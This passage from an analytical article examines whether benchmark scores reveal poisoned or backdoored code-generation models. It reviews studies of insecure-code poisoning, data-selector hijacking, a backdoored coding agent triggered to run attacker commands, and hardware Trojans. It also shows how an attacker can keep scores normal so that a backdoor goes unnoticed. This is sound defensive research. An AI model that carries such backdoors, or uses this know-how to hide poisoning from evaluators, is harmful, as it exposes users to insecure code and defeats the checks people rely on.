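Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the code is closer to the reference. In the worst case, the rate of insecure code reached about 81% with less than 6% of the training data poisoned. The scores of the two pre-trained models did not change significantly, so Cotroneo and colleagues concluded that the attack doesn't affect the correctness of the models' code and is therefore hard to detect.

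Nobody ran the generated code, so the experiment contains no direct evidence about whether it worked. Edit distance was a defensible metric, because fragments are hard to run and Cotroneo and colleagues cite earlier research in which it was among the metrics that agreed best with the correctness of security-related Python code. But a model that reproduces half of the solutions perfectly and fails on the rest could get the same average score of 48 as one whose snippets are all half right and useless.

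The statistics are also too weak to show that poisoning leaves the score unchanged. A p-value of 0.1 means that if poisoning had no effect on the score, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. That doesn't justify claiming an effect, but there could still be one. To support a claim of no change, researchers would need to decide beforehand how large a change matters and then show that the data rule out a change of that size.

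Assuming that each p-value compares 24 poisoned runs with the single unpoisoned score, the published figures give a rough 95% confidence interval for the change of about −0.1 to +1.3 points for CodeBERT and −1.4 to +0.1 for CodeT5+. The average change in similarity was therefore probably smaller than 1.5 points in either direction. This calculation treats the unpoisoned score as exact, although a second unpoisoned training run would have given a slightly different score.

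Averaging over all amounts of poison could hide a drop that appears only at the highest ones, since a run with 5 poisoned samples counts as much as a run with 40. A further analysis in the paper limits how large such a drop can have been. The choice of model accounts for 95% of the variation in the edit-distance score, and the amount of poison for only 1.2%. Given how far apart the models' averages are, that 1.2% corresponds to typical differences of about one point. By contrast, the amount of poison accounts for 37% of the variation in the insecure rate, slightly more than the choice of model.

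The test set also diluted the effect. All 100 tasks matched some targeted pattern, but in any one run only about a third belonged to the poisoned group. The published insecure rates are shares of that third. Suppose the edit-distance average covers all 100 tasks and each insecure snippet lowers its task's score by 0.06, as `md5` did in the example. With CodeT5+'s average insecure rate of 37.4%, the expected drop is 1/3 × 0.374 × 0.06, or less than one point on the 0-to-100 scale. The measured drop was 0.6. CodeBERT's score rose by the same amount, so neither change should be taken as a measurement of the poison's effect, but the estimate shows that the poison would lower the average only slightly.

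Only Seq2Seq's score changed significantly, and it rose by almost three points. Cotroneo and colleagues attribute this to the insecure snippets being shorter. Seq2Seq struggles with complex code, and the poison gave it simpler examples to learn from. They say someone could notice the attack from this change, but a team watching for damage would hardly be alarmed by a higher score.

Runs with higher similarity also tended to have higher insecure rates (a correlation of 0.44). Much of this probably reflects the gap between Seq2Seq, which scored low on both, and the pre-trained models. A model that learns its training data well reproduces both the good and the poisoned examples more closely.

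The original claim still holds in part, since similarity to the reference hardly changed while the rate of insecure code rose from zero to as much as 81%. Unit tests are needed to determine whether the poisoned models' code still works, and later experiments ran them.

### Measured similarity between vulnerable and repaired code

The 20-token function is an invented example, and PoisonPy's snippets are short. Real vulnerabilities and their patches show how similar insecure and secure code can be in larger programs. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) pairs vulnerable C and C++ functions from open-source projects with their patched versions. It groups the pairs in its test data by CodeBLEU score.

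Among the pairs that scored at least 0.75, about 44% scored above 0.95 and 65% above 0.90. Huang and colleagues left out the fewer than 325 pairs that scored below 0.75. Even counting those, more than a third of all pairs scored above 0.95 and more than half above 0.90.

These scores somewhat overstate how closely generated code would match a reference solution. Programmers patching a function usually change no more than they must, whereas a model writes its solution from scratch and may differ from the reference in many other ways. Some of the "vulnerable" functions also probably contained no vulnerability, because Huang and colleagues used three public datasets and claim only that more than half of the labels are correct. But the scores do give a rough size for the difference a similarity metric would have to detect. For the largest group of pairs, CodeBLEU changes by less than 0.05 between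 the vulnerable and secure versions.

The same closeness misled language models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned to detect vulnerable functions. They trained five models on vulnerable functions and unrelated harmless ones, without requiring explanations for the labels. Each model then labeled at least 94% of patched functions as vulnerable. The models had apparently learned to recognize the kind of function that tends to have vulnerabilities, and a patched function was still of that kind.

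CodeBLEU also varied little in Ren and colleagues' bug-fixing results, where a model receives a faulty Java function and must write the corrected one. The weakest system scored 80.8 out of 100, although programmers rated its outputs 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and only 3% of them matched the correct function exactly. The strongest system scored only three points higher, although its rating was 2.0 and 17.6% of its outputs matched exactly. The likely reason is that a faulty function already looks almost like its correction, so a model can score about 80 by changing very little.

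CodeBLEU still ranked the three systems correctly, and its correlation with the programmers' ratings was 0.98. On the task of writing Java methods from descriptions, scores ranged from 18 for the weakest system to 31 for the strongest. Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to rank systems of clearly different ability, and it is a reasonable tool for that. However, these correlations are based on only three or four systems per task, and the raters judged general quality. In bug fixing, where a small edit can determine whether the code is correct, the share of exact matches agreed with the ratings even more closely than CodeBLEU did.

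### Why security papers still report CodeBLEU

Many security datasets have no unit tests because they don't contain complete programs and nobody has written tests for them. CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, has rules that search generated code for insecure patterns but no tests of whether the code works. Abazar, De Carli and Tan (2026) give this as their reason for using CodeBLEU on it in *Improving Secure Code Generation with Category-Aware Agentic Retrieval*. They needed some indication that their method, which adds security advice to the prompt, doesn't make the code worse in other ways.

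Tests of the method covered three models and four programming languages. The share of programs without a detected weakness rose in all twelve combinations, by between 3 and 21 percentage points. CodeBLEU scores, which were 19 to 28 out of 100 before the advice, changed by less than 3 points in every combination. The largest changes in the two measures also occurred in different combinations. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2's Java programs, the share without a detected weakness rose from 43% to 63%, while CodeBLEU fell by 0.8 points. For the same model's Python programs, that share rose by only 3.4 percentage points, but CodeBLEU rose by 2.8 points, more than in any other combination.

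This experiment improved security, but CodeBLEU would be just as insensitive to a decline. If the secure share of a model's Java programs fell from 63% to 43%, its CodeBLEU score might rise slightly. Abazar and colleagues point out that a lower score may only mean that the code differs in style from the reference, and they add two benchmarks with unit tests to check whether the code works.

CodeBLEU can change substantially if the model copies the poison. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) studied generators that look up similar code in a collection before they answer. The poison was in that collection, and none of the models were trained on it. The paper compared each generated program with the poisoned example for its task and with the benign code used to make that example. For one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, CodeBLEU averaged 0.59 with the poisoned example and 0.17 with the benign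 code.

The two references must differ a great deal to produce a gap of 0.42, which looks large enough to serve as a warning of poisoning. If they differed only in one function name, any program would score nearly the same against both. The comparison also requires a copy of the poisoned example, and a team that has one already knows what to look for in the code.

Gadey and colleagues don't use CodeBLEU to decide whether an attack succeeded, because a program can resemble the poisoned example without containing its weakness, and vice versa. For example, when they added security guidance to the prompts, average similarity to the poisoned examples was nearly the same for Qwen 3.5 9B (0.498) and Code Llama 13B (0.499), but the attack succeeded in 40% of cases with Qwen and 71% with Code Llama, as judged by a language model.

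## What happened to unit-test scores in poisoning experiments

Several research groups have poisoned models and run unit tests on the code the models wrote. Their results test the formula's assumption that poisoning leaves p_other, the pass rate on all other tasks, unchanged.

The assumption that poisoning leaves unit-test scores largely unchanged holds fairly well for poison that teaches insecure code. Some poisoned models lost points, but the clearest losses appeared in comparisons with the original model before fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning may explain the drop.

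The best evidence comes from Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), who trained a clean comparison model for every poisoned one in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) had done the same in *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models*, but with much weaker models, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. Tran and colleagues compared their backdoored models with the original model, and Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) apparently did the same in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents. In *SafeTune*, Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) trained models on poisoned hardware designs, with and without a filter meant to remove the poison. The table also includes *Train in Vain*, where the poison is meant to lower the score.

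| Study | Model | Functional benchmark | Score before → after | What "before" is | Insecure rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | HumanEval | about 86%, average change −0.4 points | clean comparison model | 0% → 57% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues (history) | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | HumanEval, pass@50 | 17.7% → 14.6% | clean comparison model | 4% → 30% of prompts |
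| Aghakhani and colleagues (history) | CodeGen, 2.7 billion | HumanEval, pass@50 | 31.7% → 34.5% | clean comparison model | not given → 24% of prompts |
| Tran and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | HumanEval | 85.4% → 73.8–82.9% | original model | 2–17% → 67–95%, with trigger |
| Syros and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% → 38.1% | apparently the original model | malicious command in 95% of triggered runs |
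| Syros and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% → 47.4% | apparently the original model | malicious command in 84% of triggered runs |
| Rezakhani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | VerilogEval, pass@1 | 37.1% → 37.1% | model trained on filtered data, still backdoored | 91% → 94%, with trigger |
| Rezakhani and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | VerilogEval, pass@1 | 32.0% → 32.6% | model trained on filtered data, still backdoored | 94% → 96%, with trigger |
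| *Train in Vain* | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval-X (Java) | 38% → 20% | clean comparison model | none, the poison is not insecure |

The rates in the last column measure different things. Ren and colleagues counted insecure programs. Aghakhani and colleagues counted prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the insecure code, which gives higher figures. Their 4% is the average for the model before fine-tuning, and their figures after poisoning are averages over three versions of the attack.

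### Utility-hijacking

Companies often collect more training examples than they want to use. A program called a data selector scores each example, and the company trains only on the highest-scoring ones. A supplier who can imitate the selector can submit poisoned examples that score well, so that selection raises the share of poisoned examples in the training data. Ren and colleagues call this utility-hijacking.

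The insecure solutions came from PoisonPy, a dataset that Cotroneo and colleagues built. Of the 1,488 examples in the pool, 93 (6%) were poisoned. DEITA, a selector that rates examples by quality, kept the top 223, including all 93 poisoned ones, which raised their share to 42%. IFD, a selector that favors difficult examples, kept none of the poisoned ones.

The insecure solutions had three weaknesses: unchecked input in a system command (CWE-78), the missing certificate check (CWE-295), and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), which is the weakness behind `unsafe_load`.

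Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B six times, once with poison and once without for each of three seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. They then used a rule-based program to check 90 outputs from each model for the three weaknesses. A language model that judged the same outputs agreed with the program at least 99% of the time.

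| | Clean models | Poisoned models |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure outputs, by seed | 0, 0 and 0 of 90 | 56, 56 and 41 of 90 |
| Average insecure rate | 0% | 56.7% |
| Average change on HumanEval | | −0.41 ± 1.27 points |

Ren and colleagues trained the six models before narrowing the study to three weaknesses, then checked them again without retraining them on the smaller pool. The 42% is therefore the share of poison in the smaller pool, which may differ from the share in the models' training data. This doesn't affect the comparison between insecure outputs and HumanEval scores, since both come from the same models.

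Each HumanEval problem counts for 0.61 points, and only one combination of whole-problem changes fits the published average and spread. One poisoned model solved one more problem than its clean counterpart, one solved the same number, and one solved three fewer. The paper's summary table shows HumanEval rising from 0.86 to 0.87. This matches the pair in which the poisoned model solved one more problem, although the average across all pairs fell.

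Ren and colleagues also tested a defence that keeps an example only if two dissimilar selectors both rank it highly. Models trained on this selection produced no insecure outputs for any seed, compared with a rate of 57% for the poisoned models. Their HumanEval scores were only 0.20 ± 0.35 points higher than those of the poisoned models, which works out as one extra problem solved in one of the three pairs.

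A different kind of poison also had little effect on scores. Training Qwen2.5-7B on samples that taught it to refuse harmless requests raised its refusal rate from 0% to 94%, while its general capability score fell only from 73.2 to 73.0.

### What −0.41 ± 1.27 rules out

The 1.27 is the standard deviation of the three differences, so it describes how much the difference varied from one pair of models to another. Three pairs are too few to conclude that the true effect very probably lies between −1.7 and +0.9 points.

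A 95% confidence interval for the average divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs. It then multiplies the result by 4.30, the value from Student's t distribution for three measurements:

−0.41 ± 4.30 · 1.27/√3 = −0.41 ± 3.15

The interval runs from about −3.6 to +2.7 points, so a collapse in scores is very unlikely. If this kind of poisoning typically lowered scores by ten points, the three pairs would be very unlikely to differ by only +1, 0 and −3 problems. An average loss of three points, or about five problems, remains possible, as does an average gain of two points.

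In the earlier estimate, insecure solutions to the few HumanEval tasks that might match a pattern had a direct effect of 0.06 points. The uncertainty here is about fifty times as large. Researchers would need nearly thirty pairs of training runs to narrow it even to half a point either way, if the spread stayed the same.

The same calculation for the insecure rate gives a rise of between 33 and 81 points. That interval is also very wide, but even a 33-point rise would be a serious problem for anyone using the model, and three pairs are enough to establish an effect of that size.

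### Which model the score is compared with

Experiments by Aghakhani and colleagues show that the measured effect of poisoning on unit-test scores depends heavily on the comparison used. They fine-tuned two CodeGen models on 80,000 Python files, 160 of which (0.2%) were poisoned. They did this separately for four weaknesses and three versions of the attack. One version, first used by Schuster and colleagues, puts the insecure code openly into the training files, and the other two hide it in documentation text.

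After three passes through the data, the smaller poisoned models had an average pass@50 of 14.6% on HumanEval. The clean comparison model reached 17.7%, a difference of five problems. But the base model had also scored 14.6%, so a team that knew only the base model's score would have seen no change.

Among the larger models, by contrast, the poisoned ones did better, averaging 34.5% against 31.7% for the clean comparison model and 28.1% for the base model. Aghakhani and colleagues credit the larger model's greater capacity, which could explain why poisoning didn't lower the scores but not why the poisoned models scored higher. Even for the smaller model, the direction of the difference depends on k, because its poisoned versions had a higher pass@1 than the clean one (5.3% against 4.5%). Most of these differences are probably noise.

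A change from the base model to a poisoned one has two parts:

poisoned − base = (clean − base) + (poisoned − clean)

The first bracket is the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, and the second is the effect of the poison. Without a clean comparison model, an experiment can measure only their sum.

| Model and benchmark | Fine-tuning | Poison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M, HumanEval pass@50 | +3.1 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
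| CodeGen 2.7B, HumanEval pass@50 | +3.7 | +2.8 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval-X | +7 | −18 | −11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, HumanEval, average of five models | ? | ? | −6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SWE-bench Verified | ? | ? | −4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | ? | ? | −6.9 |

The Qwen2.5-Coder row shows results from the experiment by Tran and colleagues. Their abstract mentions a drop of less than 5%, but the scores they list for their five backdoored models average 6.0 points below the original on HumanEval and 7.6 points below it on MBPP. The model poisoned with SQL injection lost the most on HumanEval, 11.6 points, but had the weakest backdoor. It wrote insecure code for 67% of the trigger prompts in their main test, compared with 88% to 95% for the other four. A stronger backdoor evidently doesn't necessarily lower scores more. All five models went through two rounds of fine-tuning,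 and no clean model was given the same training.

The last two rows come from Syros and colleagues, whose poison trains an agent to run an attacker's command when a certain phrase appears in the files it reads, rather than to write insecure code. The functional benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks taken from real problem reports in Python projects. In each task, the agent must change the project so that the relevant tests pass.

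Syros and colleagues measured each model before and after poisoning so that they could attribute any loss to the attack. This comparison can't isolate the attack's effect, because fine-tuning on clean data can also lower scores. They cite another research group that reported a drop of about five points after clean fine-tuning in coding models of this size.

Timeouts may explain part of the drop in scores. The small models were trained to imitate solutions by a much larger model, apparently including its lengthy reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, the 4-billion-parameter model ran out of time on 137 tasks, up from 103, and the 9-billion-parameter model on 92, up from 46. When Syros and colleagues excluded the runs that timed out, the losses shrank to 2.1 and 2.3 points. This comparison slightly favors the poisoned models, because the tasks that time out are probably harder. Still, clean solutions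 by the same large model would presumably have slowed the small models too.

An attacker who trains the model can also restore its score. Syros and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for completing ordinary tasks. After 12 steps, the smaller model was back at 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified. On TerminalBench-Lite, a set of tasks that an agent solves in a command-line terminal, it scored 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%. The backdoor still worked in 96% of triggered runs. The extra training did not raise the larger model's SWE-bench score, which was 47.4% before it and 47.3% after 22 steps.

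An attacker who only plants samples in a public dataset can't adjust the model to improve its test score, because the victim does the training. This applies to the team from the opening example if it did its own fine-tuning. If it downloaded a finished model, the publisher may have adjusted the model until its score looked right.

Rezakhani and colleagues fine-tuned models to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Some of their training examples contained hardware Trojans, hidden circuits that do something harmful under rare conditions. On VerilogEval, which tests whether generated designs function correctly, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had exactly the same scores whether or not its training data was filtered: 37.1% for pass@1, 45.8% for pass@5 and 50.6% for pass@10. This is surprising for two models trained on different data, so the comparison may be less clean than it looks.

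The agreement between the two scores is weak evidence of what the poison did, because the filter didn't produce a clean model and both models were backdoored. Prompts with a trigger led to a Trojan 94% of the time with the unfiltered data and 91% of the time with the filtered data. The scores do support the narrower claim that Rezakhani and colleagues wanted to test, that filtering doesn't make the generated designs worse.

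### Poison that lowers the score

The large negative entry in the table of effects is from *Train in Vain*. Its poisoned samples are working programs too, because the researchers inserted short fragments of unrelated code that run but don't affect the result. As a check, they altered 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, and all 57,764 of the library's unit tests still passed.

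DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved 20% of the HumanEval-X problems in Java when such fragments made up 10% of its training data. The comparison model trained on clean data solved 38%, and the base model solved 31%. The gap was wider on MBPP, where the clean model solved 41% and the poisoned one 16%. CodeLlama-7B's score fell less, from 31% with clean fine-tuning to 23% with poisoned data.

Training on working code can teach a model to write code that fails, because the model learns the useless fragments inserted into the examples and puts similar ones into its own programs. The researchers used a compiler and a set of safety rules to make sure that each insertion was harmless. The model writes its own fragments without these checks, so they may use a variable that doesn't exist or interrupt a calculation.

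A control experiment supports part of this explanation. The researchers put the same fragments inside branches that never run, for example after a condition that is always false. The model scored 38% when 10% of the data was altered this way, the same as with clean data, and 35% when all of it was altered. Training on the fragments therefore did little damage unless they were in the middle of code that runs.

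A model that learns from insecure solutions to leave out the certificate check may never have a reason to do so on HumanEval, but a model that learns to insert these useless fragments can do so in any function. The fragments lower p_other, the term that makes up nearly the whole score in the formula. Whether poisoning changes a benchmark score thus depends on what the model learns from the poisoned samples, and knowing that those samples pass their tests isn't enough to predict it.

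### How to read a drop

Suppose a clean comparison model solves 141 of the 164 HumanEval problems (86.0%) and the suspect model solves 133 (81.1%). The suspect model solves eight fewer problems, a drop of 4.9 percentage points.

One way to judge the loss is to treat the 164 problems as a random sample of all the similar problems that someone could have written. The standard error of a pass rate p on n problems is then

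√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.86 · 0.14/164) = 0.027

or 2.7 points. A 95% interval reaches about twice as far in each direction, so a score of 86% is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 81% to 91%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4 points if the models faced different problems. By that standard, a loss of 4.9 points is unremarkable.

Because the clean and suspect models were tested on the same problems, a paired test can compare their results problem by problem. It ignores the problems that both models solved or both failed. The rest are either lost (only the clean model solved them) or gained (only the suspect model did). If the models are equally good, each of these problems is as likely to be lost as gained.

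| Problems lost | Problems gained | Net loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 6 | 8 | 0.12 |

The upper row has 12 tosses. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2, in either direction, is 2 · (1 + 12 + 66)/2¹² = 0.039. A split of 14 to 6 is less unusual for 20 tosses, although the two models' scores are the same in both rows. To run the test, a team needs to know which problems each model solved, so a leaderboard that lists only totals isn't enough.

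Sometimes the totals alone are enough to show that a model got worse. The SQL-injection model that Tran and colleagues trained solved 121 problems, against 140 for the original. The original had failed 24 problems, so the backdoored model can have gained at most 24, in which case it lost 43. The p-value would then be about 0.03, and it would be lower with fewer gains, so the model was worse on problems of this kind.

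The test doesn't show whether the insecure samples or ordinary fine-tuning caused the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by 3 to 7 points in the experiments with clean comparison models, but lowered them by about 5 in the report that Syros and colleagues cite. Effects of this size could account for most of the drops in insecure-code experiments or hide drops just as large.

Luck in training is a third possibility, and a paired test on two models can't rule it out. The test only checks whether those two models would also differ on other problems. Training the same model again with a new seed might change the result. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the difference between the poisoned and clean models varied by four problems from one seed to another, about half the drop in the example.

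### What a normal score is worth

A team that sees no drop in unit-test scores can work out how much this should reassure it. Suppose the team thinks there is a 5% chance that its training data contained insecure poisoned samples. Suppose also that 90% of models poisoned in this way and 95% of clean models show no drop. These two rates are only illustrative, because researchers have trained far too few poisoned models alongside clean ones to measure them.

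Out of 10,000 such models, 500 are poisoned and 9,500 are clean. Of the poisoned ones, 450 show no drop, and of the clean ones 9,025. The chance that a model with a normal score is poisoned is therefore

450/(450 + 9,025) = 4.7%

With no drop in the score, the team's estimate of the chance that the model is poisoned falls from 5% to 4.7%. A drop would have been somewhat more informative, raising the estimate to 9.5%, because 50 poisoned and 475 clean models show one. Even then, about nine in ten models with a drop are clean.

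Running more functional benchmarks doesn't help much in detecting poisoning. Ten normal scores would lower the estimated probability that a model is poisoned to 3.0% if each score were independent evidence. But the scores are correlated, because a model that keeps its ability on HumanEval will usually keep it on MBPP too.

The result depends almost entirely on how often the poison lowers the score. If only 5% of models trained on code altered as in *Train in Vain* kept a normal score (again an assumed rate), the same calculation would cut a 5% suspicion of tampering to 0.3%, so a normal score is good evidence against that kind of tampering.

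For a downloaded model, 90% is probably too low an estimate of the share of poisoned models that score normally, because an attacker who sees a drop can continue training or publish a different version. If every poisoned model scored normally and 5% of clean models showed a drop, a normal score would raise the probability that a model is poisoned from 5% to 5.2%.

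## Scoring function and security together

A team that doesn't trust HumanEval to reveal poison could add a security benchmark and score working code and secure code separately. But both scores can rise while the model gets worse at writing code that works and is also secure.

This happened to CodeLlama-7B after training with SafeCoder, a method that fine-tunes models on vulnerable code and repaired versions of it. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's scores before and after this training on several benchmarks, including the three in this table.

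| What the benchmark counts | Before SafeCoder | After SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs (HumanEval) | 25.5% | 32.0% |
| Programs without a detected weakness (CWEBench) | 47.6% | 60.6% |
| Programs that work and are secure (CWEval) | 8.9% | 7.1% |

Only CWEval tests the same program for both function and security. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) had already found the same decline. On their tasks, 31% of the original model's programs worked, but only 15% of the SafeCoder model's did. They suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code. HumanEval has almost no tasks where this would lower the score, and on CWEBench it raises the score, because a program that never opens a file can't open one it shouldn't.

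The two papers report results in the same direction but at different levels. Peng and colleagues found that 13.8% of the original model's programs were both working and secure, while Li and colleagues found 8.9%. Scores from different test set-ups are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and benchmark.

### Code that does nothing is secure

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. The task was to write code that pings a web address supplied by the user, which, if done carelessly, lets the user run other commands. A model hardened with SVEN, another training method, wrote a few comments and no code, so a security check would find nothing wrong.

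SVEN's developers measured security as the share of secure programs among all distinct programs that compile. By this measure, SVEN raised CodeGen-2.7B's score by 18 points, to 72%. When Fu and colleagues counted only secure programs that also passed unit tests, the score was 29%, 3 points above the original model's.

Counting only distinct programs is a poor way to detect poisoning. If a model writes the same insecure program nine times and a secure one once, SVEN's measure scores it at 50%. A poisoned model that has memorized one insecure solution might do this.

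*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) found a similar problem with INDICT, a system in which language models criticise a program and the generator revises it. With Llama3.1-8B, INDICT raised the share of secure programs from 64% to 80%. But the share of working programs fell from 83% to 20%, and the share that were both secure and working fell from 54% to 16%.

Broken code can also hide the effect of poisoning on the security score. Suppose poisoning makes 10 in 100 programs insecure, while poor fine-tuning turns 10 others that would have been insecure into empty functions. The share of programs counted as secure stays the same, because the empty functions count as secure.

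The evaluation has to record whether each program works and whether it is secure. Even if both checks are run on the same tasks, the two totals aren't enough to work out how many programs pass both. If 80% of the programs work and 60% are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 40%, if all the broken programs are secure, to 60%, if none of them are.

### Five ways to count

Like pass@k, the scores in the table use n generated programs per task. Of these, c pass the unit tests, v are vulnerable, and b pass the unit tests and are secure. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

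| Score | Value for one task | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) | whether the working programs are secure |
| vulnerable@k | 1 − C(n−v, k) / C(n, k) | whether the programs work |
| secure@k | 1 if none of k drawn programs is vulnerable, otherwise 0 | whether the programs work, and how many of the k are vulnerable |
| secure-pass@k | 1 − C(n−b, k) / C(n, k) | whether a program failed because it was broken or because it was insecure |
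| secure@k_pass | 1 − C(c−b, k) / C(c, k) | how many programs work |

*SALLM* (Siddiq, da Silva Santos and colleagues, 2024) introduced vulnerable@k and secure@k. The first is the estimated probability that at least one of k programs is vulnerable, so a lower score is better. The second is the share of tasks for which all k programs are free of detected vulnerabilities. Averaged over every possible draw, secure@k would equal 1 − vulnerable@k. Neither score requires a program to work. In the paper's experiments, StarCoder had the best vulnerable@k of five models but the worst pass@k, averaging 15.5%.

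Fu and colleagues introduced the last two scores. *Secure-pass@k* is the estimated probability that at least one of k programs both passes the unit tests and is judged secure. Peng and colleagues use the same formula for CWEval's joint score, *func-sec@k*, and use the name *func@k* for pass@k. The two joint scores differ in how the benchmarks decide that a program is secure.

Secure@k_pass is the estimated probability that at least one of k working programs is secure. If no program works, Fu and colleagues set the score to 0, so a model that can't solve a task scores the same as one that solves it insecurely every time.

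### Ten programs before and after poisoning

Suppose a model writes ten programs for one task before poisoning and ten after. Eight pass the unit tests each time, but the number of secure programs among those eight falls from six to two.

Pass@1 is 0.8 both times. Secure-pass@1 falls from 0.6 to 0.2. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs. Before poisoning, only four programs are broken or insecure, so every choice of five includes a secure working program and secure-pass@5 is 1. Afterwards, eight programs are broken or insecure, and C(8, 5) = 56 choices contain nothing else. The score is

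1 − 56/252 = 0.78

| k | pass@k, before and after | secure-pass@k before | secure-pass@k after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With k = 10, the change disappears entirely, because two secure programs are as good as six when one is enough.

In this example the drop is largest at k = 2, but that depends on the initial number of secure programs. If that number had fallen from 8 to 4 instead, the drop would have been 0.31 at k = 2 and still 0.40 at k = 1. k = 1 is the only value at which the drop always equals the share of programs that changed, so it shows the effect of poisoning best. It also matches what happens when a developer accepts the first program a model writes.

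Secure@1_pass falls from 6/8 to 2/8, which shows the loss of security separately from any loss of function. Vulnerable@1 also depends on whether the two broken programs contain vulnerabilities. If neither does, it rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) uses two more quantities that can be calculated from the same counts. The functionality-security gap is func@k − func-sec@k. At k = 1 this is the share of all programs that work but are insecure, and in the example it rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure, (c − b)/c, which rises from 25% to 75%.

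The researchers generated 100 programs for each CWEval task with each of 32 models. The gap was smaller at k = 50 than at k = 1 in every model family. A score at k = 50 measures whether a model can write a secure solution at all, and a poisoned model often still can.

### How CWEval, CodeGuard+ and SALLM test both

CWEval has 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWE types. Each task consists of a function signature and a description, sometimes with example inputs and outputs. Peng and colleagues made sure that every task involves a real security decision, but they avoided any hint about security, even words such as "safe" in variable names.

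One task is to redirect a user to an address the user supplied. Suppose the redirect must stay on `example.com`. A function that only checks whether the address contains `example.com` also accepts `example.com.evil.net`. It would pass functional tests, which use ordinary addresses, but fail security tests, which use addresses like `example.com.evil.net`.

Some weaknesses don't affect the return value, so the security tests also monitor the program as it runs. They set a time limit for inputs designed to make a program hang, use an address sanitizer to detect when a C program accesses memory outside an array, and check whether a SQL injection attack changed the data.

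For every task, Peng and colleagues wrote a secure solution and at least one working but insecure solution. The secure one must pass all the tests, and the insecure one must pass the functional tests but fail at least one security test. The solutions in a poisoned sample and its clean counterpart differ in the same way. Running the tests on the reference solutions shows whether the tests can distinguish them before any model is tested. SusVibes uses the same check with real vulnerabilities and their fixes.

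CodeGuard+, the benchmark from Fu and colleagues, began with 91 existing prompts covering 34 CWE types in C, C++ and Python. The prompts had security checks but no unit tests, and many were too vague to test. In one, the model had to "unsubscribe" an email address, which could mean several things. In the new version, the model has to delete the address from the database. The new version also uses SQLite, which stores data in a local file, instead of MySQL, which needs a server. The unit test creates a small database, runs the generated function and checks whether the address is gone.

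These unit tests are designed to accept insecure code. A function that sends the user an image may call Flask's `send_file` or the safer `send_from_directory`, and both pass. CodeQL determines whether the code is secure, as Abazar and colleagues explain. CodeGuard+ also does less than CWEval to keep hints out of its prompts. The prompt for this task already imports `send_from_directory`, which could steer even a poisoned model towards the secure solution.

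SALLM has 100 Python tasks, each with one functional test and one security test. In one task, a web application looks up a GitHub user's public profile. The functional test looks up a user who exists and one who doesn't. The security test passes `../user/keys` as the username, which makes the application request a different part of GitHub's API.

The web address in the printed version of this test differs from the one in the task description, so even a correct solution would fail. This may be only a misprint. Running a secure reference solution through the tests would catch such a mistake, but SALLM's tasks come only with an insecure reference solution.

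### What current models score

Among the newest flagship models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested on CWEval, the gap at k = 1 ranges from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of Gemini's programs, 94% worked, and about three in ten of those were insecure. GPT-4o had a gap of 31 points in 2024, when 81% of its programs worked and 50% both worked and were secure.

The results show how noticeable poisoning could be for different weaknesses, though nobody has suggested that any of these models is poisoned.

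Almost every model fails on log injection (CWE-117), where a line break in a user's input adds a forged entry to a log file. The models write the input to the log unchanged. If an attacker trained a model to do this, its joint score could hardly fall, because clean models rarely prevent log injection.

Some weaknesses are much more common in one programming language than in another. A program that checks a signed login token should set the signing algorithm in advance instead of accepting whichever one the token specifies. Pooled over all 32 models, 73% of working Go programs got this wrong, compared with only 4% of working Python programs. Python's usual library won't decode a token unless the programmer specifies an algorithm. Poison aimed at this weakness would therefore be much easier to detect in Python than in Go.

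An average over many weaknesses can also hide a change in one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code with eval injection, but the weakness returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A poisoned model could show a similar pattern in a breakdown by weakness, although an ordinary update presumably caused this one.

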